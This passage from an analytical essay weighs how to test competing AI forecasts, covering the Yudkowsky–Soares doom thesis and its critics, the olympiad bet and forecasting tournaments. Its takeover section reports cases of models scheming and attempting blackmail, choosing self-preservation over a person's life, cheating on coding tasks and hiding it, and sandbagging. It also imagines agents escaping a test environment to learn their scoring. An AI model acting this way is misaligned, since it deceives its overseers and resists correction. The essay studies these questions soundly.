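| What happens once AI automates AI research? | Progress accelerates dramatically | Bottlenecks outside the laboratory still limit it |
| When will AI stop failing at simple everyday tasks? | Plausibly within 5 years, probably within 10 | Probably much later |
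| Will people still outperform AI at many jobs? | Not for long after strong AGI | Yes, for at least 50 years |

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the decade. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The opposing forecast is harder to test against a date because the estimates have changed. When *AI 2027* appeared, the median estimates of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November they were 2030, 2035 and 2033. Revising a forecast on new evidence is reasonable, but a critic who waits for one of these dates to pass should record which version they are testing.

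The joint statement calls for measurements that would distinguish the two futures early, and says its authors were working on some. The four steps suggest one. The *AI 2027* mechanism is that AI removes the bottlenecks in AI research, including the last ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think some of them lie in the outside world, where software can't shorten the wait. If $w$ is the share of research time that AI can't shorten, the most it can speed up research is

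$$\text{maximum speed-up} = \frac{1}{w}$$

If $w$ is 30 per cent, research can go at most about 3.3 times as fast, however good the AI becomes. If $w$ is 2 per cent, it could go up to 50 times as fast.

We could therefore test the two views by measuring the speed of research at a leading company a year after AI has taken over nearly all of its coding, analysis and planning. A speed-up that levelled off at three or four times the earlier pace would favour Narayanan and Kapoor, while one that passed ten times and kept climbing would favour their rivals. The auxiliary assumptions are that someone can measure research speed, that the company's computing power hasn't changed enough to explain the result, and that outsiders get to see the figures. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before is the right kind of measurement, but a doubling is compatible with both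 views. The test can't distinguish between them until AI is doing almost all the research, which is when the takeoff begins according to *AI 2027*.

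## Judging a theory whose distinctive predictions come late

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a theory whose decisive test would come too late for anyone to use the result. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if anyone uses anything like current methods and understanding to build *superintelligence* (AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task), everyone on Earth will die.

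If someone built a superintelligence with current methods and it left people alive, the title's literal claim would be false. But nobody can run that test without taking the risk that the book warns about, so the dispute is over whether the book's theory implies anything that people can check sooner.

### Why the authors expect few early tests

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people can sometimes foresee an outcome without foreseeing the path to it. In passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Book Review*, they write that it is fairly easy to notice that physics allows something and to predict that someone will eventually do it, but much harder to say when. They claim to know only what would happen if someone built superintelligence soon, which they consider an easy call, and not what the headlines about AI will be in two or ten years.

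The eventual outcome of some processes is easier to predict than the steps or timing. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can predict the minute in which it will decay, but its chance of lasting an hour is $(1/2)^{60}$, or about one in a billion billion. A beginner who plays a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

But in both cases, people already have good evidence about the outcome. Physicists have watched huge numbers of atoms decay, and chess programs have beaten a great many people. People who know the outcome also usually know something about the path. An astronomer who calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth may not know its colour, but can say where it will appear in the sky next week. So this argument explains why Yudkowsky and Soares can't give a date for superintelligence, but not why a theory about how training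 shapes AI should imply little about the AI systems that people are training now.

Their other argument explains that better. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the book's website, divides the future into the time before AI could kill everyone and the time after. Developers can test their safety methods only in the first period, but the methods must work in the second. Suppose someone is thinking of making their colleague Bob dictator of their country, and first tries him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

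Researchers could try to get around this by reading an AI's internal states, or by tricking it into believing that it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that researchers would then depend on a theory of how the AI's mind works and how it changes as it becomes more intelligent, and that nobody could have tested that theory in the conditions that matter.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the problem to launching a space probe. Adler's review of the book explains that engineers can only approximate the Martian atmosphere until their craft enters it, and that the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because they failed to anticipate something. But a space agency that loses a probe can pay for another one.

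If this argument is right, an AI that would turn on people when it could win might behave as well today as one that never would. Good behaviour today would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

### The charge against the book

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Mechanize founders Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) ask that Yudkowsky and Soares's predictions about superintelligence follow from a theory that has some evidence behind it. They don't require the two to produce a hostile superintelligence, but they call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems.

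Barnett and his co-authors point out that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that its training didn't cover, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers train these models to imitate people and to seem friendly, so friendly talk is weak evidence about what drives them. Barnett and his co-authors think this reasoning would cast suspicion on anyone, even a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The colleague might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence of a plot.

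The cookie example is an argument about starting odds. It is persuasive mainly because people have a lot of experience with colleagues who bring food, and hardly any of them are poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence, so the example doesn't show what the starting odds should be there.

Barnett and colleagues also object that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't anticipate language models or predict that models with today's abilities would be easy to make friendly. After these developments, the two argued that their views had always been compatible with both.

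The two sides also disagree about the mechanism. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented birth control. Barnett and his co-authors answer that evolution can change only the genome, which contains none of what a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter in a neural network. They think raising a child is a better comparison. A child raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too.

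A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay replies that developers change those parameters through a simple scoring rule and a standard updating procedure, which together would easily fit into DNA. This seems a good reply to the claim of fine control, because a developer who can change every parameter still doesn't know which changes would produce a particular motive. But it doesn't show that the comparison with evolution holds, since a simple rule applied to well-chosen examples might still teach an AI roughly what its developers want.

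### Whether safety can improve step by step

Barnett and his co-authors expect developers to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions, watching for problems and fixing them. They say this is how OpenAI made its models much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They also reject the sharp division into before and after. They expect AI systems to pass through a middle stage in which, like Microsoft, they would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily conquer the world, and people could still correct mistakes.

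Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, turns this into something closer to a prediction in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* and the discussion below it. He says there will be many Bobs, each doing bigger jobs than the last, from intern to manager and perhaps from mayor to governor. For the book's scenario to happen, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. Barak expects people to see many failures, growing in magnitude, before any catastrophe. He accepts that people might explain these failures away, but says humanity would then have "had many shots and missed them all".

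If, to use invented numbers, each of ten generations of scheming AI had a 30 per cent chance of giving itself away, the chance that none would do so is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3 per cent. This calculation assumes that the generations are independent, but they wouldn't be, because developers who catch a model scheming will retrain it, and the retraining could remove either the scheming or only its visible signs. One participant in the discussion makes this objection and adds that developers could fix every failure they notice and still miss one at the final level of ability.

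Yudkowsky replies that a smooth path from one period to the other doesn't help, because methods developed where failures are survivable must still work where they aren't. Another participant agreed that the two situations differ but questioned how much the difference matters, since a machine that works in America usually works in Australia too. How much the difference matters is a better description of the disagreement than whether progress will be continuous. Barak thinks people can learn something useful about the next model by seeing which methods keep working as models improve, whereas Yudkowsky thinks the step to a model that could win is unlike all the earlier ones.

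Barak also says it would count against his view if superintelligence required completely different methods from today's, because lessons from current models might not carry over to it. He adds that people should then expect superintelligence later and worry less about the current methods.

### Human drives and alien drives

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing models. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, also on the book's website, they argue that a helpful AI and an AI with strange drives would look alike in ordinary use, so people should study unusual cases. They list six, all from models that companies had already released or tested:

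- An early version of one model schemed and attempted blackmail in tests.
- Several models acted out a willingness to let a person die rather than be replaced, in an invented scenario.
- A model often cheated on programming tasks.
- A chatbot produced antisemitic abuse.
- An update made another chatbot extremely flattering.
- Chatbots encouraged some users' delusions.

They say these cases are just what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and his co-authors reply that blackmail, cheating, flattery and bigotry are all distinctly human, so the cases fit a theory of "human drives" better.

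Both phrases are too vague to support much of a conclusion. People have done almost every harmful thing that a chatbot can do with words, so a theory of human drives could accommodate nearly any misbehaviour. "Alien" is also little help in predicting what will happen next, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect strange motives but think it practically impossible to predict which ones.

Some cases fit one description better than the other. S.K., a pseudonymous forum author who answered the essay point by point, mentions a model that produced obsessive talk of spirals and led users to post about it online. S.K. also notes that the antisemitic chatbot was only instructed not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could support. Almost no ordinary person would respond to that instruction by playing a Nazi. An employee had written the instructions in good faith, which also weakens the essay's claim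 that AI acts strangely mainly when someone is trying to trick it.

An AI with human drives might still be dangerous to people. S.K. argues that preventing such an AI from doing terrible things could be as hard as preventing people from doing them, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum would fear any single person who became superintelligent. So whether an AI's drives are "alien" matters less than either side suggests, though it does matter for the book's claim that an AI's goals will almost certainly be unlike ours.

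Some of the misbehaviour also has an explanation that predates Yudkowsky's writing about the dangers of today's models. The same forum discussion includes a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for moving towards the target but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles. Any researcher who knew such cases could have predicted that a model would cheat on programming tasks when cheating earned a good score, so the cheating only weakly supports the book's theory in particular.

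Another difficulty is that Yudkowsky and Soares count misbehaviour as support for their theory but call friendly behaviour a noisy source of evidence. Suppose their theory gives serious misbehaviour in the next year a probability of 0.9, a rival gives it 0.6, and someone starts with 50 per cent confidence in each. If the misbehaviour happens, confidence in their theory rises to 60 per cent. If it doesn't, an outcome to which their theory gave a probability of 0.1 and the rival 0.4, confidence falls to 20 per cent. Anyone who would become more confident in the theory after misbehaviour must therefore be willing to become less confident in its absence, and in this example the fall is larger than the rise.

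When Barak asked what evidence from current AI would change people's expectations, one of the book's defenders named either near-zero failure on safety tests that are within a model's abilities or a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a very weak model from 2019. Each would shift this person's view, but probably not overturn it. Another participant warned that developers who try to drive a failure rate to zero may mistake a falling rate for a solution.

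### What follows from being hard to test

A claim can be hard to test and still be true. If someone says that a locked safe will explode when opened, being unable to check without opening it isn't a reason to think it harmless. But a lack of tests is a reason for less confidence. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned*, by a forum author who takes the danger seriously, accepts the charge of unfalsifiability. The author also says that disagreement among pessimists is a reason to be wary of assigning high probabilities to doom. Mowshowitz, who agrees with most of the book, would likewise add "probably" to its title.

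Yudkowsky and Soares answer the complaint that they are being unscientific by referring critics to the designers of space probes. Nature is sometimes unfair, they write, and people can't test in the environment that matters. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that every danger must come with a safe experiment, but a weaker one to Barnett and his co-authors, because probe designers rely on physics that people have tested very thoroughly elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that AI has no comparable theory. The lack of one supports their case for caution more than their confidence about the outcome.

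Other defenders of the book reply that two theories that agree about the near term are equally hard to refute. Suppose two engineers disagree over whether a footbridge could carry a lorry, but both expect it to carry bicycles. A month of bicycles crossing safely refutes neither engineer, so the one who trusts the bridge can't complain that only the other's view is unfalsifiable. In the same way, the claim that superintelligence will be safe can't be proved false before superintelligence exists.

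The mathematician Olle Häggström (2017) calls people who ignore this symmetry "vulgopopperians". A vulgopopperian has a moderate knowledge of Popper and, given two competing hypotheses, finds a reason to put nearly all the burden of proof on the one he dislikes. He takes the other for granted until somebody proves the one he dislikes. Häggström was responding to two colleagues who had criticised his and Nick Bostrom's books about the dangers of AI. Barnett and his co-authors don't quite do this, because they offer their own evidence that AI is becoming safer. But their demand for early predictions applies to that view too.

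The symmetry holds only where the two theories give the same probabilities. An optimist who gives a 90 per cent chance of serious misbehaviour falling over the next two years takes a greater risk than a pessimist who gives 50 per cent, and so can gain or lose more, as Christiano could with his forecast for Codex. Yudkowsky's early belief that AI would become very powerful was a risky prediction compared with the view that it never would, but it gives him no advantage over Barnett and his co-authors, who also expect powerful AI.

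People can also test parts of the book's case separately. Lawfare divides it into three open questions: how hard it is to align AI with human wishes, whether a misaligned AI could actually overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. A slightly finer division shows which parts can be tested early:

| Premise | What people can check before superintelligence | Invented probability |
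|---|---|---|
| Training gives AI goals that its developers didn't intend | How models behave in situations unlike their training | 0.9 |
| Fixes that work on weaker models fail on much stronger ones | Whether one fixed method keeps working as models improve | 0.7 |
| An AI that could take over would try to | What models do when they believe nobody can stop them, which is only a rough guide | 0.7 |
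| It would succeed | Separate abilities, such as breaking into computers | 0.9 |

If each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, multiplying them gives about 40 per cent for the whole theory. If researchers then found that fixes repeatedly fail as models improve, someone might raise the second probability to 0.9, which would bring the total to about 51 per cent. Lowering it to 0.3 instead would bring the total down to 17 per cent. So the theory has early consequences through its premises. But tests of the third premise will remain weak for the reason the Bob example illustrates, so no early result could bring the total close to certainty.

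### What a new incident would show

Both sides already knew about the six cases when they argued over them. Later incidents would be a better test, provided one checks what each side said beforehand.

Suppose a group of AI agents broke out of a test environment to find out how the testers were scoring them. Suppose also a new model secretly did poor work on tasks it seemed to object to, although its predecessor had done them properly.

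Yudkowsky and Soares say that models keep behaving strangely, however hard companies try to make them seem normal. Both incidents would fit this claim, but so would many others. An early version of one model had already hidden its abilities in tests, so anyone extrapolating from the record of 2025 would expect more concealment. Yudkowsky and Soares would deserve some credit for expecting trouble to continue, but little for foreseeing these particular kinds.

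Barnett and his co-authors had named reward hacking, in which an AI earns a good score without doing what its developers wanted, as one of the most plausible future risks. Breaking out of a test to learn how to score well would be close to that. Quietly doing a task badly because one disapproves of it is also familiar human behavior. Their account would therefore do at least as well as the book's on motives.

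Their claim that models become safer through repeated correction would do worse, because the newer model would have a problem that the earlier one lacked. One such comparison would prove little, since a company that finds a fault may still correct it. But a model secretly doing bad work would also count against the cookie argument, which is already weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a user's report of a model that apologised when caught cheating and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. That is specific evidence that a model can work against its user's wishes without saying so, though it should change people's minds much less than evidence of a plot to kill people would.

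New incidents would support Barak's prediction most if they were also more serious than those on the 2025 list, since he expects visible failures of growing size. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny that people will see failures first. They disagree with Barak about whether corrections carry over to stronger models. OpenAI could help test this by training the gap away, keeping its method fixed, and publishing how later models behave on tasks not used in the correction. If hidden underperformance stayed rare as abilities grew, that would support Barak's view, but if the problem kept returning in forms the method didn't cover, that would support the book's second premise.

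### Four defects that people call unfalsifiability

Critics use one word for several faults, which call for different responses. Optimistic theories can have any of them too.

| Defect | In a theory of danger | In a theory of safety |
|---|---|---|
| No consequences at all | AI has a hostile motive that never affects anything it does | AI will turn out for the best, whatever happens |
| Late consequences | Superintelligence will kill everyone | Each AI will safely train a stronger successor |
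| Vague consequences | AI has "alien drives" | AI has "human drives" and is getting "safer" |
| Revision after each failure | A new route to extinction replaces each one that critics rule out | Each new failure becomes another example of learning from mistakes |

A claim with no consequences should be set aside, because its truth makes no difference to what anyone could observe or do. Neither Yudkowsky and Soares nor their main critics make such a claim.

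When a theory's consequences come late, people should keep considering it, hold it with limited confidence and test its premises. This also applies to optimistic theories. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AI systems about as capable as people could build slightly more capable successors that people can still trust, perhaps using the training methods that worked on the original systems. Suppose there are 20 such steps before superintelligence. If each step preserves trustworthiness with a probability of 0.99, the whole chain succeeds about 82 per cent of the time, but at 0.95 it succeeds only about 36 per cent of the time. Researchers can test the first step or two fairly soon, but telling 0.99 from 0.95 would take many trials, and the later steps might be harder or easier.

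When a theory's consequences are vague, we should ask its proponents to define their terms and give probabilities before the next result, and give the theory no credit for apparent successes until they do. In *More Was Possible*, Collier complains that the book doesn't fully explain its premises, and "alien" is a good example. Barnett and his co-authors should likewise say how they measure safety. A model that follows ordinary instructions more reliably than its predecessor can still do more damage when it fails, because people have given it more to do. Without a stated measure, a critic and a defender of their view could both cite the same year's record as support.

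Revision needs more care, because changing an auxiliary assumption can lead to a successful new prediction, as it did with Neptune. The theorist should record what the old version implied, count any failure against it, and claim credit for the new version only from later evidence. *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* complains that whenever someone rules out one route to extinction, a new one appears. Having several routes isn't itself a fault. If three independent routes each have a 20 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49 per cent. Ruling one out should lower it to 36 per cent. A pessimist who stays at 49 per cent by adding another route should explain why it wasn't in the original estimate.

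Optimists can avoid being proved wrong in a similar way. If they take a year without serious incidents to show that AI is safe, and a year with several to show that developers are finding and fixing problems, then no year could count against their view that developers can learn to make AI safe by trial and error. To make that view testable, they would have to say now how many incidents, of what severity, would show that problems were growing faster than developers could fix them.

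## Reading a forecasting record as evidence for a theory

Some people in these debates gave probabilities for outcomes by specific dates, and some of those dates have passed. It is easy to compare their forecasts with what happened, but harder to tell what the comparison shows about a theory, because besides their theories, forecasters use half-remembered facts, guesses about fields they don't know well, and other people's opinions.

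### The olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition in which school students attempt six problems over two days. In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano found that they disagreed about how soon an AI could win a gold medal at the olympiad. Christiano set out the terms of a bet the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would win gold by 2025, counting only systems built before the olympiad they attempted. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16.

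In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI's model worked under the students' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Christiano confirmed that the result met the terms.

The likelihood ratios for the two possible outcomes are

$$\text{gold: } \frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2 \qquad\qquad \text{no gold: } \frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 1.10$$

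A ratio of 2 is one bit of evidence, in this case for Yudkowsky. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right would now give Yudkowsky a 67 per cent chance. If there had been no gold medal, Christiano would have gained about an eighth of a bit, and the same person would have given him a 52 per cent chance.

Nobody could have expected to learn much from this bet. If 16 per cent was the right figure, Yudkowsky's average gain was $0.16 \times 1 - 0.84 \times 0.13$, or about a twentieth of a bit. If the two men had given probabilities of one third and two thirds, a medal would still have given a ratio of 2, but the average gain would have been a third of a bit. Christiano was uneasy about this at the time and would have preferred a forecast closer to even odds.

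He also wrote down in advance how he would react. A gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 per cent to perhaps 40, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to perhaps 50. It would also suggest that his error bars were too narrow. A silver or bronze medal would change none of this, since he thought those much more likely.

These figures committed him in the other direction too. He gave gold an 8 per cent chance, so if he would have moved to 50 per cent after a medal, he should have moved to

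$$\frac{0.30 - 0.08 \times 0.50}{0.92} \approx 0.28$$

without one. Four years with no gold medal should therefore have made him slightly more confident in a gradual takeoff.

### How much of the forecast came from the theory

Christiano was mostly testing his intuition about a field in which he had never worked, and he listed things he would not learn from the result. He thought it had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. It didn't test the method of extending trends, because there was hardly any trend to extend. It also didn't test his view that progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been investing in automated proof.

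Christiano at first wrote that, after a medal, anyone who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as him. A commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable, since neither man seemed to have spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the remark to a footnote. He said the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, but people really want to know whose model of the world is right.

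Invented weights can illustrate how much difference this makes. Suppose each man's forecast has probability $w$ of being what his theory implies. Otherwise his theory implies nothing specific about the olympiad, and the best estimate is a shared guess of 12 per cent. If $w$ is 0.2, the chance of gold on Yudkowsky's theory is $0.2 \times 0.16 + 0.8 \times 0.12$, or 12.8 per cent, and on Christiano's it is 11.2 per cent.

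| Weight on the theory (invented) | Gold on Yudkowsky's theory | Gold on Christiano's theory | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 8% | 2 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 10% | 1.4 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 12.8% | 11.2% | 1.14 | 53% |
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 1 | 50% |

The commenter's 1.05 corresponds to a weight of about 0.07. At a ratio of 2, four wins in a row would raise even odds above ten to one, but at a ratio of 1.14 it would take eighteen.

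A low weight seems right here, given Christiano's reasons. Another commenter put the chance of gold at 30 per cent and, when asked why, said it was just an intuition. The medal favours that forecast over Yudkowsky's by a ratio of 1.9, nearly as much as it favours Yudkowsky's over Christiano's, even though the commenter's forecast was not based on any theory of takeoff.

The choice of question also matters. Yudkowsky emphasised that they chose this bet only after he had named several developments he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as a \$10 trillion training run or world output doubling in four years. Christiano didn't expect the training run either, at least until people had already faced the main dangers of AI, and nobody could settle the question about output soon. They bet on the olympiad because they could resolve that disagreement, although it wasn't close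 to the centre of their dispute. When the result came in, one reader of the old thread admitted losing track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

### Why the medal was less informative than it looked

The uneven difficulty of the 2025 problems makes the result even less informative. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. Chen gave ratings between 5 and 25 to the five problems that the systems solved. He gave the sixth a 50, a rating he had given to only two other olympiad problems since 2000, and neither system found even the right answer.

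By then, other AI systems had already solved harder problems. In May, Google announced that its Deep Think system had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad. A specialised Google system had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 international olympiad, though it missed gold. So each 2025 problem was either no harder than those AI could already solve or far beyond them. Epoch AI does credit the new systems with reliability, because each had only one submission and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

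Christiano had allowed for an easy year. He gave a 4 per cent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem and 8 per cent to one winning gold, because the AI would have several attempts and one set of problems might suit it. In 2022 a commenter who had served on the jury of a similar competition wrote that, if the problems resembled those of 2015, a specialised program might score 35 points without being able to make any progress on the hard sixth problem. Systems did later score exactly 35 points by fully solving five problems, but they were language models and not the kind of program he had in mind.

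Epoch AI's argument is about what someone already following the field could learn in July 2025. By the previous winter, prices on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, implied a chance of about 80 per cent, so most of the evidence against Christiano's 8 per cent came before the medal. The bet still shows that he was too pessimistic in 2022, but treating the medal as a new surprise in addition to the earlier systems would count much of the same evidence twice.

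Some traders also argued that a new model solving the 2024 problems should count if it had never seen them. Christiano ruled this out, and the market resolved on 9 December. Naming a judge in advance was sensible, because Yudkowsky's original wording was about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, and someone could have claimed to have won in spirit whatever the competition's result.

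### A tournament with 169 forecasters

A single bet is too little evidence about anyone, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, collected many forecasts from many people. It did this through its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the participants were 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of the superforecasters ranked in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a year of an American intelligence agency's tournament and stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions.

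The participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, and could earn money both for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6 per cent among experts in the relevant fields and 1 per cent among superforecasters. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion.

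Three years later, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had given to what happened in AI. The first three outcomes are high scores on standard tests.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
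| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. On the olympiad, Christiano's forecast of 8 per cent was close to the experts' figure, and Yudkowsky's 16 per cent was about seven times the superforecasters' figure.

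The four outcomes weren't independent, because all of them depended largely on how fast language models would improve. A person who misjudged that would have got all four wrong. Multiplying the ratios, which assumes independence, gives about 65 to one in favour of the experts. Treating the outcomes as a single question and using the average probabilities, 24.6 and 9.7 per cent, gives only about 2.5 to one. The right figure lies between these, probably nearer the low end.

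Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but here the experts made the larger error. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost \$3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected \$4.50, and it cost \$7.50. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so quoting only the AI results or only the hydrogen price would misleadingly make one group look better than the other.

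Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but even the medians didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

### Short-run skill and long-run beliefs

The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) had already done something similar when it preferred the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophic risk, based partly on what it called scant evidence about the two groups' track records.

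The 2025 results didn't support using the record in this way. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, meaning that the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest. The superforecasters' past successes are therefore now a weaker reason to accept their low estimates, but the record doesn't favor the experts' estimates either.

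One explanation is that people who were worried about AI and people who weren't had made similar forecasts about the near future. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who thought AI very dangerous made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. If two groups give similar answers to short-run questions, scoring those answers can't distinguish the groups, however many questions they answer.

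Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried other people were. They also suspect that participants looked more freely for evidence to confirm their beliefs as the risk of embarrassing feedback fell. This is plausible, but someone who honestly applied a theory on which the years before a fast takeoff look ordinary would produce the same pattern of forecasts. The pattern alone therefore doesn't show which was happening.

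In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to find questions whose answers would narrow their disagreement by 2030. The worried group gave AI a 20 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave it 0.12 per cent. The participants expected the answer to one of their best questions to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or about one percentage point.

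The same difficulty appeared in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which scores 421 people's forecasts of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most of them expected very rapid progress. Their median forecasts were about right for most technical tests, but they expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annual revenue of \$16 billion, and it reached \$30.4 billion. Those who thought machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected this later. Epoch AI points out that someone who thinks the tests measure the wrong thing can expect rapid gains on them and still expect transformative AI to take decades.

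It is also unclear whose views the tournament's "experts" represent. Only five domain experts forecast whether world output would grow by more than 15 per cent in any year before 2100, and their median probability was 25 per cent. When 23 domain experts answered the same question in a survey after the tournament, their median was 5 per cent. The superforecasters' median was about 3 per cent both times. According to a commenter on the institute's announcement, about half of the experts had dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The forecasts of the few who chose to stay are much weaker evidence about the theories common in their field than about their own views.

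The institute now repeatedly surveys a larger panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year. The panel defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work at an affordable price. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave it an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century. If it does, experts expect it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047.

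These answers imply a chance of roughly 40 per cent by around mid-century for both groups. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a chance of about 20 per cent that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that such a system existed, while the domain experts gave 46 per cent. The comparison is rough because the definitions and the people differ, but it suggests that the superforecasters have moved towards the experts after making larger errors than the experts did. The superforecasters also moved further on the panel's repeated question. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, their average rating of AI's likely importance by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

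The panel may still have underestimated how fast models were improving. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80 per cent success on METR's measure, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3.1 hours. If the forecast proves too low, that would be evidence about how the panel handles fast-moving trends. It would not be direct evidence about the date of 2050, which also depends on how far success at self-contained software tasks carries over to every other profession.

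Researchers have no established method for making that step. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, but calls extending such methods to long-range questions an open problem. In 2030, the institute will have another set of answers and can check whether people who were accurate over two years were also accurate over eight.

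### Scoring the 2008 debate

Old arguments offer a longer test, provided that someone can work out what the participants predicted. In 2023, a writer on the forum LessWrong went through more than 700 pages of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and related material from 2008 to 2013. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* looks for statements on which later events are strong evidence, and asks which man's followers those events would have surprised more. The writer chose a single large document to avoid picking out only the best or worst remarks. Five disagreements seemed relatively easy to judge:

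| Disagreement | Who did better, according to the 2023 scoring |
|---|---|
| Hanson thought Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, was a promising route to AI. Yudkowsky didn't. | Yudkowsky |
| Yudkowsky expected AI before computer copies of human brains. Hanson thought the copies slightly more likely to come first. | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Yudkowsky thought AI systems would find it hard to exchange what they had learned. Hanson thought designs would converge and make it easy. | Hanson |
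| Yudkowsky thought improvements to one AI project would seldom help others. Hanson thought they would spread. | Hanson |
| Yudkowsky thought algorithms mattered far more than computing power. Hanson put more weight on hardware. | Hanson |

The writer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better and that his policy of relying on concepts with a record of successful prediction had held up well.

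If the third item went to Yudkowsky, he would lead three to two. Several readers would have given it to him, because companies mostly train each new model from scratch and can't easily combine what two language models know. Others replied that researchers do transfer knowledge between networks. The third and fourth items also both depended on whether AI designs would converge, and counting them as one item gives a draw.

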